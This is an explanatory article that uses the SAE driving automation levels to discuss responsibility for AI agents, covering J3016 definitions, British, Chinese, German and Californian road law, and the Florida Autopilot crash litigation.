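# Self-driving car autonomy levels as an analogy for responsibility in AI agents

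## The SAE levels, AI agents and kinds of responsibility

The SAE levels of driving automation are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, that describe how a human and a machine can divide the work of driving. They range from Level 0, where the human does all of it, to Level 5, where the machine does all of it anywhere a person could reasonably drive. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, publishes the levels in a document numbered J3016. Carmakers, journalists and legislators use them, as do people arguing about who should be held responsible for a crash.

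Since 2023 several authors have proposed similar levels for AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. A car that steers itself and an agent that spends its user's money raise much the same worry, that something will go wrong while the machine is doing the work and the person who might have stopped it will not be paying attention, or will have no reason to. How far the comparison can go depends first on what J3016 defines, which is less than is often assumed.

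The definitions below come from the April 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced it on 20 September 2026. The new edition has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels and includes a warning that these are not the definitions. It keeps the six levels and the main rules for applying them.

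### The vocabulary

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. SAE International bases the task's limits on J. A. Michon's 1985 model of driver behaviour, which divides driving into operational effort (split-second steering corrections), tactical effort (whether to overtake, how fast to go) and strategic effort (whether to travel, when, where to and by what route). The task covers operational and tactical effort but leaves strategic decisions to the user, even when navigation software helps. A ride-hailing fleet may automate routes and even destinations, but SAE treats this as serving purposes that a human dispatcher or a company has set.

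A driving automation system performs part or all of this task "on a sustained basis", meaning that it keeps working between events and responds to them. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it only intervenes for a moment. Old-fashioned cruise control doesn't qualify either, since it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. A system that performs the whole task while it is running is an *automated driving system*.

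Each feature has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to work. One feature may work only on freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. A human can take over the driving or stop the car. An automated system can bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The system may only be able to stop in its lane, but it is better to pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system might handle a traffic jam very well but have no reliable way of getting the car to safety when a sensor fails.

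Where the design relies on a human for the fallback, the system sends a *takeover request*. SAE International calls it a request to intervene, and expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after sending it. The "fallback-ready user" who receives it must be fit to drive and receptive to the alert but need not watch the road. SAE compares this person to someone who notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored either. Some failures come with no alert. The user should still notice and act if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

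### Five questions, six levels

A feature's SAE level depends first on whether it handles steering or speed on a sustained basis. If it handles neither, it is Level 0, however sophisticated it is. If it handles one while the human handles the other, it is Level 1. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead. If it handles both at once while the human watches the road, it is Level 2. Features at Levels 1 and 2 detect some things, such as the lane the car is following, but the human has to catch the events they cannot recognise or respond to.

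If the feature also does all the watching and responding, it performs the whole dynamic driving task, and the human stops being the driver. Its level then depends on the fallback. The feature is Level 3 if its design relies on a human for the fallback even some of the time, for example if it can pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder but needs a human where there is none. A Level 4 feature must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own whenever the need arises.

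Level 4 and Level 5 differ in their domain. A Level 4 feature works only within set conditions, while a Level 5 feature works wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, so it may still wait out a white-out snowstorm. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 5 car may also stop at the Canadian border if the reason is legal or commercial rather than technological.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain | Person in the driver's seat |
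|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Human and system | Human | Human | Limited | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human | Limited | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
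| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because a Level 4 feature may also prompt the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel, for example when the freeway ends. The difference is that if that person is asleep, the Level 4 feature brings the car to a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, the manufacturer may add a last resort that stops the car in its lane, but the committee does not require it and considers it a function of the vehicle rather than part of the fallback.

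Control over the driving also changes between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system hands over as soon as the user asks, while a Level 4 or 5 system may delay. The committee gives the example of a car in a fast convoy with very small gaps between vehicles. A human might not be able to drive safely there, so the system can leave the convoy before handing over.

### One car with four features

An SAE level applies to a feature, and one car can have features at different levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistance feature, a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, all of which may share much of the same hardware and software.

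Suppose the owner drives this car to work. On the streets near home she uses no automation, so she is driving at Level 0. On a main road she switches on the cruise control but keeps steering, which is Level 1. On the freeway she changes to the highway feature, which steers as well. She is still the driver, and she is supposed to watch the road and correct the feature's errors. When traffic slows to a crawl, she engages the traffic jam feature. The system now performs the whole dynamic driving task, and she becomes a fallback-ready user who need not supervise it. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave the feature's domain, so the system sends a takeover request and she becomes the driver again. At the office she gets out and sends the car to find a parking space. She is now what the standard calls a dispatcher, and if a sensor fails in the garage, the car must perform the fallback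 itself.

So the car as a whole has no level. To work out which jobs were the owner's at the time of a crash, an investigator has to find out which feature was running then and whether a handover was under way.

This is one reason why the committee advises against the term "autonomous vehicle", which attaches the automation to the vehicle. The committee also objects that autonomy, in law, means the capacity for self-government, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. This objection matters for any comparison with AI. The committee would also reject "autonomy levels", a popular name for the SAE levels. It avoids using the word "control" on its own for a similar reason, because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it.

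### Four statements that readers often miss

J3016 imposes no requirements. SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". If a supposed Level 4 shuttle occasionally relies on a remote human to perform the fallback, it is fair to say that the shuttle is really Level 3, but it doesn't follow that the shuttle is unsafe or breaks a rule. In the 2026 edition, SAE International added to the scope that the document is not a safety standard. However, the 2021 edition lists answering questions of scope for laws and regulations among the purposes of the levels, so the committee expected lawyers to use its vocabulary. Legislators have since attached duties to categories much like the SAE levels.

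Manufacturers assign the levels to their own features. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 5 feature therefore stays at Level 5 when it meets one road it cannot manage, and a prototype Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises every mile from behind the wheel. US federal policy took the same approach in September 2016. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that manufacturers were to determine their own system's level from SAE's definitions, and that the road safety regulator would tell them if it disagreed.

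*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says the stated level and domain amount to a promise from the developer to the public. That seems right, but a company can promise less than its product appears to deliver. The user's role depends on both the design and the instructions, so a manufacturer can keep a very capable feature at Level 2 largely by designing it for supervision and telling drivers to keep watching. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, points to newer Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that change lanes without being prompted. Drivers may find such a system hard to tell from Level 3. The difference is in what the manufacturer expects of them, and they may not know it.

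The committee also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories without ranking them. Level 4 is no better than Level 2 and need not be more advanced, and there is no Level 2.5. Airport people movers have run at Level 4 for decades, because a fixed, fenced-off track is a very easy domain. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. The committee concedes that the division of roles and the difficulty of the conditions are independent, and that it combined them into a single scale for simplicity.

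Kim and colleagues observe that people go on using the levels as a ranking despite the disclaimer, and they cite earlier critics who faulted J3016 for implying that automation increases in a straight line and that more of it is better. The critics have a point, because the questions that generate the levels are cumulative, and each asks whether the system also does something more. A reader who sees the numbers 0 to 5 and a growing share of work for the machine will naturally think of a ranking. The committee wrote for specialists, but even specialists can misapply the levels. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, whereas J3016 excludes it as a momentary intervention and counts continuous lane centring as Level 1 instead. The public misunderstands automation far more. Kim and colleagues report a survey from before any Level 3 car had reached the European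 market, in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car.

Finally, a "role" in J3016 is what the design expects a person to do, whether or not they do it. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, in the standard's words "even while s/he is neglecting it". Someone who falls asleep with a Level 3 feature running is still the fallback-ready user, although they can no longer respond. This keeps the classification stable, since a car would otherwise change level each time its user fell asleep. It also means that we can't tell from the level what happened on a given trip, or whether the design's expectation was reasonable for a human.

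### Where the levels came from

In 1978, long before anyone could buy a car that steered itself, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels for how a human and a computer share a decision. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human makes the decision and the computer carries it out. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At level 6, it tells the human what it will do in time for the human to stop the action. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have since tried to adapt a later version of this scale to cars, partly because it allows for shared control between human and machine.

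J3016 descends directly from a German report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, written by T. M. Gasser and colleagues and published by the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) in July 2013. The report had its own set of levels, which SAE International acknowledges it largely adopted. SAE added a sixth level for full automation and supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition". J3016 describes its classification as "technical rather than legal", but its origin in a legal study may help explain why lawyers find it so convenient.

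SAE International published the first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in January 2014. It gave detailed definitions only for the top three levels, and later editions filled in the rest. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the standard grew from a shared technical vocabulary to cover the human roles in driving automation, and then fleet operations and remote assistance. By 2021, the standard had separate names for the dispatcher who puts a driverless car into service and the remote assistant who tells it that an object in its lane is an empty bag, though neither of them drives the car.

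### What an AI agent is

Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, where the computer chooses and the human approves, will look familiar to anyone who has used an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal that a user has set. Suppose a user types, "Book me a flight to Lisbon for Anna's wedding, for under 200 euros." A chatbot could answer with a list of flights and leave the booking to the user. An agent searches the user's email for the date, compares fares on several sites, picks a flight, fills in the passenger details and pays with a stored card. It chooses these steps itself and may change its plan, for instance when the cheapest fare sells out.

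There are usually three parties besides the agent. The *user* is the person it acts for. The *deployer* is the organisation that offers or runs it, in this case perhaps a travel site. The *developer* built the underlying model or the agent itself, and one company may be both deployer and developer. The deployer may have added an *approval prompt*, which makes the agent show the user what it is about to do, here paying for the ticket, and wait for permission.

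The user in this example set the destination and the budget. The agent chose the day, the airline and the route. In a car, these would be strategic choices, which are outside the dynamic driving task.

### Five senses of responsibility

In 2021 BASt proposed three driving modes for explaining automation to the public. As Kim and colleagues summarise them, the driver has full responsibility in the assisted mode, while the vehicle has full responsibility in the automated mode until it prompts the driver to take over. Giving a vehicle full responsibility makes sense if "responsibility" means the job of driving, but not in most other senses, since a vehicle cannot feel guilt, go to prison or pay for repairs. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of the word using an invented story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. Five of those meanings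 matter for cars and agents.

A driver is using a Level 2 feature on a freeway. She looks down at her phone, the feature fails to recognise a stopped van, and the car hits it.

She was responsible in the sense of *having a task*. Watching the road was her job, even while she was neglecting it. A level in J3016 determines responsibility only in this sense.

*Causing the outcome* is a different matter, and she was not the only cause. Her inattention contributed to the crash, but so did the feature's failure to brake, and perhaps the spot where the van had stopped. A thing can be a cause without having had any task, as when a nail in the road causes a crash.

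Whether she *deserves blame* depends on what she knew and what she could have done. If she had fainted, few people would blame her. If the manufacturer's advertising had persuaded her that the car would stop by itself, many would blame her less and the company more. Her task and her part in causing the crash would be the same in both cases.

*Criminal liability* requires proof that a particular person or company committed an offence defined by law. People can behave badly without committing a crime, and they can commit some minor traffic offences without being at fault.

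The *duty to compensate* concerns who pays the van's owner for the damage. This is usually an insurer that had no task on that freeway and did nothing wrong. An employer may owe compensation for an employee's driving, and in some countries the keeper of a car owes it even if they were not at fault.

The kinds of responsibility can be separated in the same way for the flight to Lisbon. Suppose that the agent finds an email about Anna's engagement party, mistakes that date for the wedding date and buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. The user had given the agent the task of finding and buying the ticket, and if there was an approval prompt, she had kept the task of checking it. The causes include the agent's misreading, her brief instruction and possibly a prompt that displayed the price in large type and the date in small type. How much blame she deserves for pressing "approve"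 depends on how easily she could have noticed the mistake. Nobody has committed a crime, but since an agent normally owns nothing, the user bears the cost unless the deployer, the developer or an insurer has to cover it.

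## What road traffic law says when the car is driving

When a car driving itself runs a red light and hits a cyclist, its SAE level may identify who had the task of driving. Legislators still have to decide who faces the penalty, who compensates the cyclist and who must make sure the car stops running red lights. These can be three different parties, and usually will be under the newest British rules.

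The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, most of which is not yet in force, sets out those rules. It follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. Its core provisions apply to Great Britain but not to Northern Ireland, which has its own road traffic laws.

### The self-driving test

Under the Act, a car counts as an authorised automated vehicle only if the Secretary of State, in practice the transport minister, has approved it as one. To pass the minister's self-driving test, the car must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the car's equipment controls its motion and that nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Level 2 features therefore fail the test,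 however well they steer, because they are designed to rely on a human watching the road.

Under the test, a car travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. What counts as acceptably safe will depend largely on a statement of safety principles, which the minister must draft. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these cars than without them. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

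A car may also pass the test in some places but not others. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give the example of a car that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight, whose authorisation would cover only those conditions. The minister must specify where each feature may drive and how a user switches it on and off. If a car has several features, the descriptions must make it possible to work out which one, if any, was running at a given moment.

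### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity* at all times, and a public register will name it. The entity does not have to be the manufacturer, but it must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It must ensure that the car keeps passing the self-driving test, even long after the sale. For example, the Department for Transport suggests that the minister could require a self-driving feature to keep driving legally when traffic laws change.

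The Act has a separate term, "traffic infraction", for things a car does that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person did them. When an authorised car speeds, the government can impose a financial penalty on the self-driving entity, order it to comply with its obligations or order it to provide redress, but nobody prosecutes the company for speeding. A single infraction is also legal grounds for the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's consent. So when a human hands over the driving, the criminal liability for it mostly disappears, and a company takes on regulatory liability instead.

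A company can be criminally liable if it misleads the regulator. The Law Commissions found that existing offences, including fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps, so Parliament created new offences for withholding safety information or giving false information. Each company may have to nominate an individual to answer for this information. That individual shares the criminal liability, but has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

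The minister must also assign each feature one of two modes. A *user-in-charge* feature drives for part of a journey, such as the motorway section, and needs someone in the car who can drive the rest. A *no-user-in-charge* feature can handle a whole journey, as in a driverless airport shuttle. These journeys also need a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems along the way. The Department for Transport likens this operator in some respects to a bus operator. Two organisations may therefore be responsible for the same shuttle. The regulator will turn to the self-driving entity if the shuttle jumps a red light, but the operator will have to account for a breakdown across a tram line that nobody notices for an hour.

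### The immunity and its exceptions

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, deals mainly with the person in the driver's seat. A user-in-charge is someone in an authorised car, with a user-in-charge feature running, who could take control but is not doing so. Under section 47, that person commits no offence arising from how the car is driven. The immunity covers signals and lights, and offences as serious as causing death by dangerous driving.

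Section 47 doesn't protect the user from any other charges, and under section 49 the user still counts as the driver for other purposes. Users need not watch the road, but they must have a licence, be fit to drive, stay awake in the driver's seat and keep off their phones. They must also make sure the car is insured, any load is secure and children are wearing seat belts. Anyone who switches the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state commits a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

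The user cannot move to the back seat to sleep either, because a user-in-charge feature is authorised to drive only while someone is in a position to control the car. Using the car on the road this way is another new offence, which carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone.

Section 48 lists the exceptions to the immunity. The main one concerns a *transition demand*, the UK Act's term for a takeover request. After the demand, the user has a set period to take control, and the immunity doesn't cover what happens once that period ends. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls and charges, or parking offences if the user has voluntarily left the car where it stands.

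The last exception is for tampering. A user loses the immunity if the feature is running somewhere it isn't authorised to run, and the user caused this by deliberately interfering with the car's equipment or knows that someone else did. Otherwise, the user keeps the immunity even if the feature runs where it shouldn't. That risk falls on the company, which seems right because the company can design the feature not to run there.

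### One trip by the clock

Suppose a woman joins the motorway in a car with an authorised self-driving feature for motorways, but drives by hand. She is legally an ordinary driver, so if she carelessly hits a van, she can be prosecuted and her insurer pays.

At 17:45 she switches the feature on and becomes a user-in-charge. At 17:52 the car misses a temporary speed limit sign and passes a roadside camera much too fast. She has not committed a speeding offence, because speeding concerns the way the car is driven. The car has committed a traffic infraction, for which the regulator can pursue the self-driving entity. If she was texting at the time, she has still committed an offence.

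At 18:05:00 the car approaches roadworks it cannot handle and issues a transition demand. The Act requires that she get enough time to prepare and then take over, but the number of seconds will have to be set in regulations. Suppose she has thirty seconds.

If the car hits a van at 18:05:20, while she is still looking for her glasses, she keeps the immunity. The minister must set requirements designed to ensure that a car keeps driving autonomously, safely and legally throughout the transition period. If the car fails to do so, the self-driving entity is responsible.

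She might instead take the wheel at 18:05:25 with the van only a few metres ahead. She is now the driver, but the car put her in that position. Under section 47, she commits no offence if the crash results from something the car did while she was user-in-charge, unless her driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

At 18:05:30 the period ends, and the car must alert her that it has. Ten seconds later the car hits the van, and she has not touched the controls. She can no longer rely on the immunity, but losing it does not make her guilty. Section 49 treats her as a driver but attributes to her only what she actually did, not manoeuvres of the car that she didn't cause. A prosecutor would therefore have to base the case on her failure to take control, and a court would have to decide whether that failure was careless or dangerous driving.

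The minister must also require cars to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and the user regains her immunity if the offence results from a breach of that requirement. This could matter in many crashes after a missed demand. A car that slows to a stop with its hazard lights on might still cause a collision, but one that hits a van at 60 miles per hour has probably not dealt safely with her failure to respond.

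| Time | What has happened | Can she be convicted over the driving? | Whom can the regulator pursue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | She is driving | Yes | Nobody, for her driving |
| 17:45 | The feature is running | No | The self-driving entity |
| 18:05:00 | The car has issued a transition demand | No | The self-driving entity |
| 18:05:30 | The transition period has ended | Possibly, unless the car failed to deal safely with her silence | The self-driving entity, if the car broke its requirements |

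To use the section 47 immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that a valid transition period had not already ended. If she argues instead that the car did not deal safely with her failure to respond, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most of this evidence will be in the car's data, which a private individual may struggle to obtain or interpret.

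### The insurer pays first

The van's owner wants compensation whatever the outcome of the prosecution. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable for the injury and damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that the woman was careless or that the software was defective. The woman can also claim for her own injuries. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, possibly the manufacturer.

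The Department for Transport treats this insurance rule as the main route to compensation, and the 2024 Act keeps it. Under the 2018 Act, the minister keeps a list of the vehicles the rule covers. The 2024 Act will replace that list with authorisation, so the same decision will remove the user's criminal liability and bring the car under the insurance rule.

The rule separates compensating the victim from establishing what went wrong, which lawsuits usually combine. The victim is paid promptly, even if the insurer and the manufacturer then argue for years. An insurer is better able than an injured cyclist to take on a manufacturer, especially as the minister may require the self-driving entity to share data with insurers. But the insurer's right to recover the money depends on product liability law. If defects in driving software prove very hard to establish, motorists will end up paying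 for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums.

The crash at 18:05:40 is less clear-cut, since one could dispute whether the car was still "driving itself" after the period had ended. The van's owner could probably claim on the woman's compulsory insurance either way, but might have to show that she was at fault if the car was no longer driving itself.

### Why the test does not use SAE levels

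British law defines the self-driving test and the two modes without reference to SAE levels, and the categories don't match. The user-in-charge mode would cover both a Level 3 traffic jam feature and a Level 4 motorway feature in a car that someone must drive the rest of the way home. No-user-in-charge features would be at Level 4 or Level 5. The mode depends on whether the journey needs a human driver at some point, whereas the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on who performs the fallback.

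Some Level 3 features might not qualify for authorisation in Britain, because SAE International doesn't require a Level 3 car to do anything in particular if its user ignores a takeover request, while the British minister must impose a requirement for that case. Under J3016, a fallback-ready user should also react to a burst tyre, but a British user-in-charge who failed to do so would keep the immunity for the car's driving, because no transition period had ended.

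Under the Department for Transport's account of the policy, a person who has to monitor the driving remains responsible at all times, and legal responsibility changes only when nobody has to monitor it. J3016's six levels would add nothing to that decision. They would also be an awkward basis for immunity from prosecution, because they record what manufacturers intend their cars to do, whereas the British test requires a minister to be satisfied that the car can actually drive itself.

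The same boundary governs advertising, because drivers who believe that an assistance feature can drive the car may stop watching the road. The Law Commissions recommended making it a crime to market a car as self-driving without authorisation. From 7 January 2027, businesses may not use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself" and "autonomous" for a vehicle unless the government has listed or authorised it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", since that describes one function and doesn't suggest that the car drives itself.

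### China: traffic violations and damages

On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress began considering a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, with a chapter on automated vehicles. The legislature took public comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft's wording is narrower than its reputation for making carmakers responsible for what their cars do.

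*Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, uses some of J3016's vocabulary without its level numbers. An automated-driving vehicle performs "all dynamic driving tasks" within its designed operating conditions, while a driver-assistance function helps with part of them. The ordinary rules still apply to a car with only driver assistance and to an automated car whose automated function is off. Manufacturers and importers must ensure that the automated function cannot start outside its designed conditions.

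Under Article 97, if the car breaks a traffic rule while the automated function is active, the manufacturer or importer must submit to the authorities' handling of the violation. This is roughly what the Chinese phrase, *jieshou chuli*, means. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) translates it as being "responsible for handling" the violation, which might suggest that the company investigates itself. Elsewhere in the draft, the same phrase applies to ordinary car owners, who have thirty days to answer a violation caught on camera, so the company takes the motorist's place. If the company believes that the violation had nothing to do with the automated function, it has to prove this.

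Different articles cover compensation. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to its limit. If two motor vehicles collide, the party at fault pays the rest. If a car hits a pedestrian who was not at fault, "the motor vehicle party" pays, and a motor vehicle party that was not at fault pays no more than 10%. Manufacturers and sellers are liable for crashes caused by defective products. The *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, which accompanies the translation, places the crash and insurance articles for automated cars within this general framework.

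These rules are hard to apply when nobody was driving. Suppose an automated car hits a van while the car's owner is reading a book and has done nothing wrong. The draft doesn't state whose fault counts as the car's. The van's owner may have to prove a defect to recover anything beyond the compulsory insurance, a burden that Britain's rule that the insurer pays first was designed to remove. The State Council, China's cabinet, will decide how the compulsory insurance works for automated cars and could still fill some of the gap.

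Press coverage has tended to conflate responsibility for traffic violations with liability for accident damages. In the Yicai article *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, 武 (2026) described the violations rule accurately, then quoted Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese passenger car association, as saying that the human used to bear full responsibility, that the carmaker now bears it while the system is active, and that the revision gives a basis for determining responsibility for accidents. That is broadly right for red lights and speed limits, but the draft has no equivalent rule for damages. According to 武, an earlier rule did cover accidents: the ministries that set up China's pilot programme in 2023 made the organisation using the vehicles primarily responsible for accidents during automated driving, and required at least 5 million yuan of insurance for each Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle.

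The Supreme People's Court also left compensation to existing law in an opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026 according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). The lawyer Tian Yongwei explained its rules on cars in 法治日报's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a panel discussion in a Chinese legal newspaper. Courts should decide compensation for crashes under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, whether the car was driving itself or assisting a driver. Victims can sue the manufacturer or seller over a defect. If a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with the driver's fault, as when the driver falls asleep and the car's alarm fails to sound, the driver and the manufacturer or seller may both have to pay. Buyers can also claim against companies that mislead them about a car's level of automation.

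Most Chinese drivers will see no change under the draft, because their cars have only driver assistance. In the same discussion, the former prosecutor Tian Zhipeng noted that when a Level 2 system runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and the licence points and cannot pass them to the carmaker under current law.

China's technical rules also use the numbered levels. 武 reports that GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard sets conditions that a system must meet before a company can sell it. Cui argued that mandatory standards had already made carmakers responsible for the safety of an active Level 3 system. That may be true as a regulatory duty, but it doesn't settle how a court should divide the repair bill for the van.

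### Germany and California

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow cars in which the human may look away from the road. Under the German Act, unlike British law, anyone who switches on a highly or fully automated function and uses it to control the car is still legally the driver. Drivers may turn their attention elsewhere, but they must take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when they should realise from obvious circumstances that the function can no longer handle the situation. A German driver would therefore breach a duty by ignoring the burst tyre that a British user-in-charge could ignore without losing immunity.

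German legislators could keep a human as the legal driver partly because victims rarely need to prove that the driver was at fault. The keeper of a car was already liable for the harm it caused, whether or not anyone had been careless. In 2017 the legislature doubled the limits on that liability for crashes caused by automated functions. An amendment in 2021 allowed cars with no driver in approved areas. Each of these cars has a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre but need not watch it continuously.

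In California, a police officer who saw an empty car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, state law has allowed the officer to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a traffic fine, but the department controls the permits that manufacturers need to operate, so the sanction is regulatory, as it is in Britain. The department has also defined the autonomous vehicles it regulates as those at J3016 Levels 3, 4 and 5. The levels work reasonably well for this purpose, because the department only needs to know which vehicles require a permit.

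### Rules that few people have used

Very little of the British scheme for responsibility has taken effect yet. The general provisions in Part 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* came into force on the day the Act was passed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, two sections followed on 1 January 2026, extending the older offences of tampering and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. Most of Part 5, which sets up permits for driverless taxis and buses, took effect on 15 May 2026.

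The minister can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. In July 2026, Simmons & Simmons reported that the statement was still a draft, open for consultation until 9 September, and that much of the wider scheme still depended on regulations. The government had earlier aimed to bring the whole Act into force from the second half of 2027. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee noted in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe. British courts therefore have not yet applied section 47, and nobody knows how long a transition period will be.

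Statutes can establish who should answer for a crash, but whether the arrangement works depends partly on the last few seconds before impact. 武 reports concern in the Chinese industry about systems that switch themselves off just before a crash. Article 97 of the Chinese draft applies to violations committed "while the automated-driving function is activated", so a manufacturer might argue that the function was no longer active when the violation occurred. The British drafters dealt with this more carefully, since section 47 protects the former user-in-charge from the consequences of what the car did earlier. But even that protection assumes that someone can reconstruct those seconds from the car's data, and that most people will take over in time after a transition demand.

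## Crashes and court cases

Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before a fatal crash in Florida, which led to the first federal jury verdict on a death involving the system. Under a rule like China's, which applies only while the automated function is active, lawyers might have argued over the timing. It mattered much less in Florida, because Autopilot is a Level 2 feature and the human was the driver before and after it switched off. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

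### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a 2019 Model S. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. McGee had engaged Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode that limit but left the automatic steering on, and reached 62. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

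About 66 seconds after that message, the car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching down for it. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

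McGee accepted that watching the road was his task, and he testified that he knew before the crash that he, not the car, had to react to stop signs. He also testified that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about eleven seconds at his speed. But he said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can know that a task is his and still rely on the car as a backup.

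### What was supposed to be wrong with the car

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and took Tesla to trial. Nobody denied that McGee had been careless, so the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed the car with careless drivers in mind. They said the car was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did too little to keep them attentive and did not brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

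The complaint about roads concerned the operational design domain. Tesla wrote in its manual that lane centring was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The plaintiffs relied on a definition of the domain that matches J3016's. Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides when a feature is appropriate to use. Both sides were right about the vocabulary, but J3016 doesn't cover whether a manufacturer should enforce the limits it sets, which was a question for product liability law.

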